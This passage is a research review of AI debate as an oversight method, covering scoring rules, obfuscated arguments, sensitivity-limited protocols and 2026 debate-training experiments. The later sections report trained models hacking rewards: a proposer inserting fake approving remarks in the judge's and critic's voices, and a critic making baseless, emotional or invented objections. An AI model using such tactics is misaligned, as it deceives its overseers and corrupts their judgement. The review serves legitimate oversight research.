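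A scoring rule also rewards debaters for accurately predicting whatever determines their score. If a judge determines it and wrongly refutes 1% of true leaves, an honest debater maximizes his score by giving each leaf a 99.0% chance, because that is how often she will accept it. The dishonest debater should say 98.9%, only a tenth of a percentage point lower. Both have learned to predict the judge.

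### What economists say about costly checks

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which someone has a prize to give away, each contestant knows how much they deserve it, and checking a contestant's claim is costly. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) worked out the best way to award the prize when no money can change hands.

Suppose a foundation has one grant and three applicants, who each state how much good their project would do. The foundation favours one of them, Ann, and sets a threshold of 70. If the other two claim 60 and 50, Ann gets the grant and the foundation checks nobody. If either of them claims at least 70, the foundation checks the highest claim, and whoever made it gets the grant only if it is correct. An applicant whose project is worth 60 has no reason to claim 85, because the check would expose him. Ann has no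 reason to exaggerate either, since her claim matters only when the foundation might check it. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the best rules are essentially of this kind.

Under the rule, Ann can win on an unverified claim without penalty. An applicant whose claim survives a check gets the full grant, and the foundation pays for the check. The only penalty is losing the grant, and it applies only to applicants whose claims are false.

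This works because the foundation learns from the check how good the project is, whereas a judge who checks a leaf learns very little about F. If the dishonest debater lost nothing but the prize when the judge refuted her, she would still expect about 0.99G.

A designer might then want heavier penalties, but these are often unavailable, for instance because the check comes too late or is too unreliable to justify them. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies the closest economic match to a stake, a contest in which the winner faces a limited penalty if his claim proves false. With many contestants, the best rule puts everyone above a threshold on a shortlist, adds a fraction of those below it, and draws the winner from it at random.

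A small example shows why shortlisting weak contestants helps, even though it looks wasteful. Suppose the prize is worth 100 points and the penalty can take back only 60, so a weak contestant who pretends to be strong keeps 40 if he wins. If admitting weakness gave him no chance, he would lie. If the organizer shortlists at least 40% of those who admit it, admitting weakness is at least as good for him as lying. A debate could do something similar by giving partial credit to a debater who says she can't prove her claim, though the credit would have to be large if the penalty for bluffing were small.

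Most debates have only two sides, and the theory is less settled for so few contestants. In the model of Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, the highest claim wins, but the rules limit how high or low a claim can be. For debaters, this would be like treating 98% and 99.99% as the same answer. *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments, Third Version* assumes costly checks as well as limited penalties. Its best rule generally treats all contestants above an upper threshold alike, and all those below a lower one alike, but the upper group disappears when there are few contestants. So a small change in the assumptions removes the case for capping strong claims. The work supports punishing refuted claims and leaving confirmed ones alone, but it is less useful as a source of exact rules for debate.

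### Objections that cost nothing

A debater can waste the judge's time with objections as easily as with claims. Under the rules in Barnes and colleagues' writeup of the 2019 experiments, a debater could either cede an objection, which added it to her argument, or challenge it. One of the challenged objections became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the whole debate.

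The team noticed that this gives a losing debater good reason to object. If Bob has a 10% chance of winning, he gains from any objection that is more than 10% likely to prevail. If he raises one that is 20% likely to prevail, challenging it would reduce Alice's chance of winning from 90% to 80%. If ceding it would leave her with 85%, she will cede, even though the objection is probably wrong. The team had been telling judges to assume that a ceded objection was probably valid, and said they were fairly sure this assumption was incorrect.

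A penalty for failed objections could correct this. If Bob had to pay an eighth of the prize whenever his objection failed, his expected payoff from raising it, as a share of the prize, would be

0.2 − 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1,

the same as from keeping quiet. A good objection would hardly suffer. One with a 95% chance of success would lose less than 1% of the prize in expected penalties.

The penalty has to come on top of losing the debate, because losing means little to a debater who expects to lose anyway. A rule that the research team proposed but hadn't tested illustrates the problem. Alice could accuse Bob of changing what he meant by an earlier statement. Bob's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement, would then answer the same question as Bob. If Alice's teammate could tell which of the two answers came from Bob's teammate, Alice's team would win. A commenter pointed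 out that a blind guess is right half the time. A team with less than an even chance of winning should therefore make the accusation, even if a wrong guess means losing the debate. Any such challenge needs a test that a baseless accusation almost never passes.

The forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* instead proposes payoffs under which a debater who has lost an argument does better by conceding than by inventing more replies. In a zero-sum debate, he has no reason to concede, since there might not be time for anyone to answer his next bad reply. But rewarding concession can also lead an honest debater to give up. If Alice lies and Bob expects her to answer his true objection with another lie that the judge will believe, he may concede to take the smaller loss.

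### Paying to have a point examined

The rule that Barnes and Christiano adopted, which they call a recursion payment, makes debaters give up points to choose the debate's direction. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to give up a small part of their score to have some point examined further. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater gives up the points and chooses what to examine. If both are, one of them is picked at random.

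The payments were meant to stop debates from looping. In an earlier version of the rules, a randomly chosen debater picked the next point, so a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever she was chosen. The debate might then go on indefinitely without reaching anything the judge could understand. If she had to pay 1% of the prize each time, doing this a hundred times would cost her the entire prize.

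The same payment can defeat a circular argument if the judge believes a disputed claim only when somebody has traced it to something she can check. Suppose Alice says that a list adds up to 92 because its halves add up to 50 and 42, and that the first half must be 50 because the total is 92 and the second half is 42. Bob gives his own total, 91, and doesn't pay. If Alice doesn't pay either, the judge sees two unsupported totals and believes neither. If Alice pays, she is only paying to repeat her circular argument. If Bob can break his total into additions the judge can do, he can pay for a few rounds and win.

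The payment has to be small enough for an honest debater to finish the debate. In the prime-counting game, Bob may need twenty rounds to reach a single number. At 1% of the prize per round, he would spend a fifth of it, but at 5% he would spend all of it. A recursion payment therefore limits how deep either side can take a debate.

Charging for rounds does not solve obfuscation, as Barnes and Christiano acknowledge. Suppose the prize is 100 points and the charge is one point per round. Bob would lose ten points to reach a leaf of the argument for F, with a 1/1,024 chance that it is the false one. That chance is worth about a tenth of a point, so he is better off refusing. If Alice takes the charge for the ten rounds herself and chooses a branch at random each time, she almost always ends at a true leaf and can still have 90 points left.

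### Who pays when a challenged claim holds up

If Bob challenges a claim that proves to be well supported, Alice should receive no penalty. She may have left out the support because there was no room for it, and penalizing her for having to provide it would teach her to make only claims that nobody would bother to question. In the economic models, confirmed claims also carry no penalty.

Deciding how large Bob's penalty should be is harder. In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, he loses everything if the step he disputes is correct. This rule is reasonable there because he can run the program himself and find the wrong step. But under the same rule, a debater who knows only that an argument contains an error somewhere would never challenge it.

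Rewarding Bob for successful challenges could make up for this, but only if the reward is very large. If he picks leaves of the argument for F at random and the judge makes no mistakes, he fails on average 1,023 times for each success, so the reward must be more than 1,023 times the penalty for a failed challenge. If the judge wrongly refutes 1% of true leaves, Bob gains on average from challenging the argument for F when the reward is more than about 90.2 times the penalty, and from challenging an honest argument when the reward is more than 99 times the penalty. These equal the limits on Alice's stake because Bob now wins the points she loses, and transferring them doesn't make the judge any better at telling the arguments apart.

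A sensible compromise is to charge Bob points according to what he says. If he says that the second half of the list adds up to 41, not 42, he is making a claim of his own and should stake points on it. The stake gives a trained debater less reason to learn to make spurious objections. If he only asks Alice to support her figure, a small recursion payment is enough, because he hasn't said anything false. Alice shouldn't receive that payment, because she could then gain points by withholding support until Bob asks for it.

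## Whether a score can tell obfuscation from a hard but true argument

Charges, stakes and recursion payments all turn the events of a debate into points. The points can depend on the arguments, the objections and the results of any checks, but not on facts that nobody has put before the judge. So under any scoring rule, honest and dishonest debates that look nearly alike to the judge must earn nearly the same score on average.

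### How far apart two scores can be

A transcript t is everything the judge sees in a debate, including the results of her own checks. H(t) is the probability of that transcript when Alice argues honestly for a true answer, and D(t) is its probability when she argues dishonestly for a false one. The *total variation distance* between H and D, written δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of transcripts. It is 0 if every transcript is equally probable in both kinds of debate, and 1 if the judge can always tell them apart.

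Suppose the score s(t) always lies between a and b. The honest debater's expected score exceeds the dishonest one's by

Σ [H(t) − D(t)] s(t) = Σ [H(t) − D(t)] [s(t) − a].

The two sums are equal because H and D each add up to 1, so subtracting the constant a changes nothing. Now leave out every transcript that is more likely under D. This can only increase the sum, because s(t) − a is never negative. Over the remaining transcripts, H(t) − D(t) adds up to δ, and s(t) − a is at most b − a. The difference in expected score is therefore at most

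δ(b − a).

Suppose an honest argument looks the same as the 1,024-leaf argument for F but has no false leaf. A judge who checks one random leaf without error has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false leaf in the dishonest argument, so δ is 1/1,024. If scores range from 0 to 100 points, no scoring rule can make the two expected scores differ by more than about 0.1 points. If she checks 50 different leaves, the limit rises to 4.9 points.

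A wider range of scores allows a larger gap, which is how the stake of 95G in the earlier example made only the honest argument worth making, but it also makes the scores noisier. Over n independent debates, the total variation distance is at most nδ. To identify which debater produced the transcripts 75% of the time, starting from even odds, someone needs a distance of at least 1/2. With δ at 1/1,024, this takes at least 512 debates, however many points are at stake in each.

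The bound doesn't show that δ is small in any particular debate. In the experiments with science fiction stories, an opponent could often quote the passage that exposed a lie, so honest and dishonest debates looked quite different. A rule can help much against obfuscated arguments only if it brings more information into the debate or steers honest debaters towards arguments that a liar can't imitate.

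### If there were a flaw, somebody would have found it

An honest debater might try to add information by arguing that her opponent, Bob, is as capable as she is and has every reason to look for a flaw, but hasn't found one. In the RSA-2048 example, this argument favours the honest side, whose proof is short.

The strength of Bob's silence as evidence that the argument is sound depends on f, the probability that he would find a flaw if there were one. If the judge starts at 50–50 and Bob finds nothing, she should give the argument a 1/(2−f) chance of being sound. This is 91% if f is 0.9, but only 50.02% if f is 1/1,024. If a demonstrated flaw is the only visible difference between the two kinds of debate, f equals δ.

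The judge therefore has to know f, but a dishonest Alice will also claim that Bob would surely have found any flaw. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why an honest debater may be unable to convince the judge of this claim. It may be false because her argument is also too large for Bob to search. It may be true without her knowing it. Or she may know it for a reason she can't convey in a debate, such as an intuition formed by seeing many examples.

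A commenter on their post suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. The person who replied agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the reasons for suspicion to be hard to justify in a debate.

Measuring f would be better than arguing about it. The test from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* does something similar by having Bob set Alice problems with answers he already knows, but whether he can make such problems depends on small details. For example, a puzzle might ask for an input that makes a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling function that is very hard to reverse, produce a given output. If Bob may choose the output, he can make a solved example by picking an input, running the function and using the result as the target. If the output is fixed in advance, he has to solve the puzzle himself.

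In the comments, one of the post's defenders suggested another test for tasks such as finding the best available option. Bob gets more computing time, and the judge checks whether the answer changes. This works if more effort gradually produces better answers, but not for factoring, where a search may reveal nothing until it finds a factor.

Even a direct measurement of f might mislead. Researchers could plant errors in honest arguments and count how many Bob finds, but he might find 90% of those and a smaller share of the errors in arguments that a debater had built to hide them.

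### Penalizing sensitive arguments

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) try to change which arguments honest debaters make. Under their protocol, Alice loses if a few wrong subclaims could overturn her conclusion, even if all her subclaims are true. Unchecked subclaims carry no penalty of their own. Bob only has to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them is false.

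The main example is a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 400 of 600 papers meet this standard. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 300 do, so at least 100 of her 400 do not. Bob can pick one of the 400 at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding a paper that does not.

To extend this to other kinds of argument, Li and colleagues use *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Any 100 of the 400 supporting papers form a sensitive block. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the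 smallest total weight that meets this condition:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every sensitive block.

In the example, he gives each of the 400 papers a weight of 1/100 and the other 200 a weight of zero, so ρ is 4. Finding the best weights is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem.

Before the debate, the designer sets a limit on ρ, and everyone agrees on a rule for combining the subclaims, such as a majority vote. Alice answers the main question, and each round then runs as follows.

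1. Alice divides the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true. She loses if her answers don't lead to her stated conclusion under the rule.
2. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. If it exceeds the limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim for the next round, and Alice must stand by the answer she gave to it.

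After d rounds, a human judges the subclaim they have reached, and Alice wins if her answer is correct.

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false. Correcting all her false answers to the subclaims would correct her conclusion as well, so those false answers form a sensitive block. The block has a weight of at least 1, and all the subclaims together have a weight of at most ρ. Bob therefore picks one of her false answers with a probability of at least 1/ρ. She then begins the next round with a false answer, and the same reasoning applies again. Over d rounds, the probability that she loses is at least

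ρ^−d.

With a limit of 4 and five rounds, a single debate has a 1/1,024 chance of catching a false answer, so about 4,700 debates are enough to catch it at least once with 99% probability. By comparison, if each claim rests on 600 papers or other subclaims, the full argument has about 78 trillion leaves. An honest Alice never loses, whatever Bob does, if she can find an argument within the limit and answer all its subclaims correctly.

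This guarantee assumes that the human judgement at the end is right. If the judge wrongly refutes 1% of true leaves, as in the stake example, the stake can be up to 99 times the value of winning before an honest debater expects to lose by playing. With ρ at 4, deterring a liar takes a stake of about 3 times that value in a one-round debate and about 90 times in a five-round debate. So when sensitivity is low, the range of stakes that deter liars but not honest debaters is wide in a short debate and very narrow in a long one.

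### A true majority can lose

Suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her claim. A mistake about any one of them would remove the majority, so each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, which makes ρ 50. If the limit is 4, she loses immediately, even if she is right about every paper. The table shows how ρ falls as the majority grows.

| Papers Alice counts in support, out of 99 | Mistakes needed to overturn the majority | ρ | Chance that one random pick exposes a false majority |
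|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 | at least 4% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | at least 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | at least 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | at least 51% |

With a limit of 4, Alice needs 66 papers. The protocol therefore requires two thirds, although the question is about a simple majority. It wrongly penalizes a true majority of 50 to 65 papers unless she can find a different argument for it.

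Li and colleagues defend this by saying that people should distrust an argument that depends on every piece of evidence while relying on fuzzy human judgement at each step. This is reasonable for a review of scientific papers, where two careful readers may disagree about whether a paper supports a claim. It is less reasonable for a vote in a parliament of 99 members, where ρ is still 50 even though anyone can count the 50 votes that settle the matter.

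The limit can also encourage Alice to lie in support of a true conclusion. Suppose 55 of the 99 papers support it. If she reports this honestly, ρ is 9.2 and she loses. If she falsely claims 11 more, for a total of 66, she passes the sensitivity check. Bob then picks one of the false ones only a sixth of the time, so she wins a one-round debate five times out of six.

This is consistent with the proof, which guarantees an honest Alice a win only when she has an argument within the limit. But it matters for training, where a debater repeats whatever wins. If 25 debates were held on the question and Alice were counted as wrong for losing any of them, her chance of winning with the exaggeration would fall to about 1%. She would still lose if she reported the 55 papers honestly, so she would have no good way to defend her true conclusion with this evidence.

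### Ten steps that each look safe

The 1,024-leaf argument for F does much better under this rule than the honest count of 50 papers. At each fork, the claim is true if both of its subclaims are true. Each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so both need a weight of 1. This makes ρ equal to 2, so the argument stays within a limit of 4 at every step. Bob picks a branch at each fork by tossing a fair coin, so his chance of reaching the false leaf after ten rounds is 1/1,024, the same as if he had picked a leaf at random.

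A claim that needs all n of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of n. If Alice had presented the 1,024 leaves in a single step, ρ would have been 1,024 and she would have lost immediately. She keeps every step within the limit by spreading the leaves over ten levels, but the sensitivity still multiplies from level to level.

The designer could limit the sensitivity of the whole tree instead. A limit of 100 would rule out the argument for F, but it would also rule out every true argument that depends on more than 100 separate steps all being correct, including many mathematical proofs. The rule again can't distinguish an obfuscated argument from an honest one with the same structure.

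Sensitivity is still a better target for a penalty than length. Suppose Alice supports every claim with three subclaims, any two of which are enough to establish it. If she says all three are true, the claim can be false only if at least two of them are false, so ρ is only 3/2. After ten levels, the tree has 59,049 leaves, but Bob catches a false answer on average at least once in every 58 debates. A penalty for each unchecked leaf would be far larger for this argument than for the argument for F, though this argument is much easier to check.

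Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that debate could be trusted only for arguments in which a random search would find a flaw. Such an argument must be either small or so robust that its conclusion is correct unless the argument contains many flaws. Fractional block sensitivity quantifies the second condition. It also shows how much redundancy a long argument needs, which the earlier discussion of obfuscation left vague.

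### Why a better protocol would not help much

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. It assumes that human judgement is a black box, meaning that a checker can ask for a human verdict on any claim but can't otherwise work out what people would say. The bound holds even if the checker sees the whole argument tree in advance, has an honest Bob to help it, talks to Alice as much as it likes, and chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

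Suppose every step in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, no two leaves ask the same question, and the checker can ask m questions. Then some other set of human answers would reverse the main conclusion but change the checker's chance of accepting it by at most

mρ^−d.

The proof is closely related to the δ bound. Because the checker can ask only m questions, there is some sensitive block of leaves for which the probability that it asks about any leaf in the block is at most mρ^−d. Suppose we reverse the human answers to those leaves, leave the rest alone, and run the checker on the original and new answers with the same random choices. The two runs are identical until the checker asks about a reversed leaf, so the transcripts differ with a probability of at most mρ^−d. Therefore δ is at most mρ^−d under any scoring rule.

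For a tree with the same shape as the argument for F, the neglected block may be a single leaf. To be right at least 90% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false, a checker needs at least 820 questions, which is 80% of 1,024. Someone who knows nothing more about the leaves can't search them much more efficiently than Bob does by tossing coins, so his coin tosses aren't a weakness of this particular protocol.

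The black-box assumption matters a great deal, though. In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest debater's claim that no range contains a factor is as sensitive as the argument for F. Yet a quick test shows the number is composite without finding which range contains a factor. The test works because arithmetic connects the answers about different ranges, whereas in the proof the answer to one leaf reveals nothing about the others.

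Complexity theory has produced powerful proof systems by using such connections. Li and colleagues think it's implausible that these methods could work for human judgement, because that would require something like reading the code that implements it. By their account, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs proofs with a single prover and no opponent under either of two assumptions. One, a special case of low sensitivity, is that errors in a small fraction of the human answers wouldn't change the result. For example, if changing the result takes errors in at least 5% of the answers, ρ is at most 20.

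The other assumption is that the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. This avoids the lower bound, but nobody has shown that people's opinions about papers or physics follow such a pattern. Finding an argument with a different structure is a more promising way to avoid the bound, because the theorem applies to one argument tree at a time.

### The stability condition

The idea of restricting sensitive arguments comes from prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains points in proportion to his error if she is right and loses them if she is wrong.

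This leaves Alice to find the mistake. When she supports F with A and "if A then F", Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and give each a 50% probability. Neither of them knows which one is false, so if Alice says that Bob's probability for A is too low, she is as likely to lose points as to gain them. A dishonest Alice therefore gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

A dishonest Bob can use the same method against a true claim. Suppose the claim depends on 1,024 true leaves, and Bob says that it is certainly false. At the first fork he gives each branch a 50% chance of being false, and he halves that chance at each later fork. Each estimate is consistent with the last, and after ten forks he gives the leaf a 1/1,024 chance of being false. An honest Alice knows that the leaf is true, but Bob's estimate is off by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so she can win very little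 for pointing out the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. In the 600-paper example, ρ is 4, so Bob can't deny a true majority without being wrong by at least 25 percentage points about one of the papers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest ρ for which an argument is stable equals its fractional block sensitivity. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

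Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses when Bob's error shows. Her expected score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), on a scale where the final round is worth up to 1. If Alice is always wrong, her expected score is at most a small error term, which Bob can shrink by doing more computation. The gap between honest and dishonest scores therefore shrinks exponentially with depth, as it does in the protocol of Li and colleagues.

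Prover-estimator debate has further weaknesses that the newer protocol avoids. Its guarantee for Bob holds on average over many questions, and his winning strategy depends on Alice's. The proven bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten. Under the newer protocol, Bob can use the same strategy against every Alice and on every question.

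Both protocols can safely handle an unstable argument, since a dishonest Alice gains little from one in the first protocol and loses if it exceeds the limit in the second. Stability matters for completeness, because Alice may not know how to make a stable argument for a true claim.

### Whether honest arguments are stable enough

In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes wrote that the technical work impressed her but didn't solve the examples from 2020. She thought it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She had never doubted that a judge could stop obfuscated arguments by ignoring everything that might be one, but she saw the difficulty as doing this without also rejecting honest arguments.

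Barnes read the stability condition as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. That reading is slightly too strong under the corrected definition, which allows a claim that needs two subclaims because its ρ is 2. But after ten such steps, the guaranteed reward for honesty is only 1/2,048, so the practical objection still holds.

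Irving replied that he agreed. The post says the work doesn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Brown-Cohen and Irving could show that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, using a method of correcting errors by majority vote that goes back to John von Neumann. They asked whether a human judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell whether the pieces were independent. If she can't, a debater might present one doubtful source three times and make a fragile argument look robust.

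Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, gave the result more weight. He suspected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realized that such arguments need only threaten completeness, and thought the result should change those people's minds. His point about the theory seems fair. But a protocol that rejects most hard true claims would be of little use for the questions debate is meant to answer, so Barnes has the stronger argument about practice.

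She saw some grounds for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most claims, or most of what debaters know may have a short and stable argument. She wrote that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. A likely exception, she added, is a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations, because it may know what a sentence means without having a compact argument that a person could follow.

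A protocol might also detect whether debaters would know where to look for a flaw. Mathematicians can quickly judge whether a proposed lemma in a primality proof is correct, so they would know which part of the proof to attack, but they can't quickly judge which range of numbers contains a factor. Barnes thought a protocol that could detect this difference could safely accept some large and unstable arguments, but nobody in the discussion had such a protocol.

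Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead suggest that debaters write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would handle proofs in which every step matters. It would help less with the water jets example, where the argument depended on a chain of physical reasoning in ordinary language.

Irving wanted more experiments with human participants and more datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. He said later studies had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. Pfau proposed a debate about whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater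 would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clear, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

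## Training debaters before a judge who can demand support

The story and code experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates for points. Reinforcement learning trains a model to do this by having it make many attempts, scoring them by the judge's verdicts, and making the kinds of attempt that score well more common. If a bad argument reliably wins points, debaters will probably find it. In 2026, several teams studied what debaters learn when a critic can object that a solution lacks proof.

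### Objections that fit any solution

In a July 2026 project, researchers trained one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, to play both a proposer, who solves a competition mathematics problem, and a critic, who comments on the solution. Short debates ended after the critic's comments, while in longer ones the proposer replied and the critic spoke last. The judge of whether the solution was correct was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, in some runs and a copy of Qwen in others. Two baselines had no critic. One based the reward on the judge's verdict on the solution alone, and the other based it on an answer key.

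The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, both kinds of debate finished above the judge-alone baseline and below the answer-key baseline. With the Qwen judge, the curves nearly coincided, since that judge could already classify almost every solution correctly. The curves come from a single random seed, so the ranking is tentative.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to attack whatever the proposer wrote. It called correct solutions incomplete, or complained in harsh, emotional language that they were not full proofs. In the longer debates, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then condemn it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge began to reject far more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly.

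The proposer could still improve because training compared eight attempts at the same problem and rewarded each for beating their average. Suppose half the attempts are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of those and 40% of the wrong ones. The average is 60%, so correct attempts score an average of 20 points above it. If the critic's attacks lower the two rates to 30% and 5%, the average falls to 17.5%, and correct attempts still score an average of 12.5 points above it. The proposer still learns to favor correct attempts, but more slowly. A penalty that takes equal points from all eight attempts doesn't affect what the proposer learns, because the average falls by the same amount.

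### A demand for proof in the judge's instructions

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. They used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. These were harder than the July project's problems, which they describe as largely within reach of that project's model before training. Their debaters started from a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems by itself and did not change during training.

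Alice writes a solution, Bob criticizes it, and the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. If she gets six of the eight votes, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. One model plays both Alice and Bob. The researchers use the answer key to measure accuracy but not to reward the debaters.

Under the judge's instructions, Alice may use standard definitions and well-known facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof. If she cites an advanced theorem, a paper or a competition solution without proving the result in full, the judge must count her solution as incorrect. The judge decides which results are advanced. The instructions include a warning that Alice might cite results that don't exist.

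The judge therefore treats these claims as false unless they are proved, and one missing proof is enough to lose the debate. This rule conflicts with another instruction, which says Alice wins whenever her final answer is correct. If she reaches the right answer using a true but unproved theorem, a judge who follows the citation rule will wrongly penalize her. Alice's usual prompt doesn't mention the rule, so she could learn about it only by losing votes.

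The rule probably did little harm in these experiments, because school competition problems rarely need advanced theorems. But the judge had the same rule with and without a critic, so we can't tell from this study what effect the rule had.

### What the critic added

The table shows the highest accuracy that Alice reached on problems outside the training set.

| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
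|---|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic added 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, which is the 45% of the gap that Kenton and colleagues report. This percentage depends heavily on the single run with the answer key. If that run had peaked one point higher, the figure would be 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. They also calculate a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one question as independent.

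They consider what happened after the peak more important. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising, but with one, accuracy stayed close to its peak. That stability would be valuable on tasks without an answer key, where nobody could tell when to stop training.

Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments in the voices of the judge and Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and Alice must count the possible typing orders for the rest. She assumed that letter 9 always comes next, which allows one order for each of the 2^7 = 128 possible sets of earlier letters still in the pile. She added remarks in which Bob and the judge found her logic sound, and the real judge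 repeated her steps and accepted the answer.

The correct answer is 704. If k earlier letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 positions, or the secretary may have typed it before lunch. A critic could have shown this with one example, in which the secretary types letter 7 after lunch but before the boss brings letter 9.

Bob did find errors of this kind. In one debate, Alice claimed that the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers was about 15.86, when it is actually about 15.97. Bob pointed out that no such numbers give Alice's value, and the judge checked his reasoning and rejected her answer.

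Bob also learned to object to correct solutions. Early in training he often conceded, but later he rarely did, even when his prompt told him to confirm correct answers. His most convincing objections were to steps that Alice had skipped or not justified. He also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but seldom won a majority of the votes this way. In one debate, Alice reduced a problem to a quadratic equation and found both roots, and Bob complained that she hadn't proved there were no other solutions. A quadratic has at most two roots, and the judge rejected the objection after working through the algebra.

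It is hard to tell how often such objections succeeded, because Kenton and colleagues mainly report the judge's performance as a single number, the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let a and b be the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and c and d the numbers of correct and wrong ones she rejects. The coefficient is

(ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who guesses. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A lenient judge who accepts 65 correct solutions and 15 wrong ones scores 0.49. A harsh judge who accepts 35 correct solutions and no wrong ones scores 0.48. The coefficient can therefore stay almost the same while false penalties increase, in this case from 5 to 35.

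### Limiting what the critic can write

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues then limited his critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted points in proportion to any excess. His private reasoning still had no length limit.

In a post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed without the limit. Even with it, Bob used bold type and capitals and told the judge that Alice's flaws were catastrophic and irrefutable. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the limit may also prevent Bob from explaining subtle mistakes.

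The word limit deducts the same points per extra word from a true criticism as from a bluff, so it makes winning by writing at length harder but does little about short lies. Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, the same model without private reasoning and limited to answers of fewer than fifty words. With this judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem.

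Letting Alice reply improved her accuracy under the weak judge, almost to the level she reached under the ordinary judge without a reply. In preliminary runs, the extra turn did not help under the ordinary judge. Alice spoke last in these debates, whereas the critic spoke last in the longer debates of the July project.

Some of Bob's objections didn't claim that anything was wrong. In one debate he asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative in Alice's solution, which was correct. Under one version of his prompt, he should do this when he can't find a mistake. A stake would not discourage it, because nobody can refute a request to look carefully, but a small penalty for each request might.

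Kenton and colleagues also tested two changes relevant to the penalties discussed earlier. In the first, Alice wrote short numbered steps without a critic, which should have made her work easier to check. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary baseline and then declined faster. They suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics. In the second, tried in preliminary debates, they allowed draws, which are one way to treat an unproved case. The results were no better than without a critic. Neither result shows that a better version would fail.

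### Whether it matters that the critic lies

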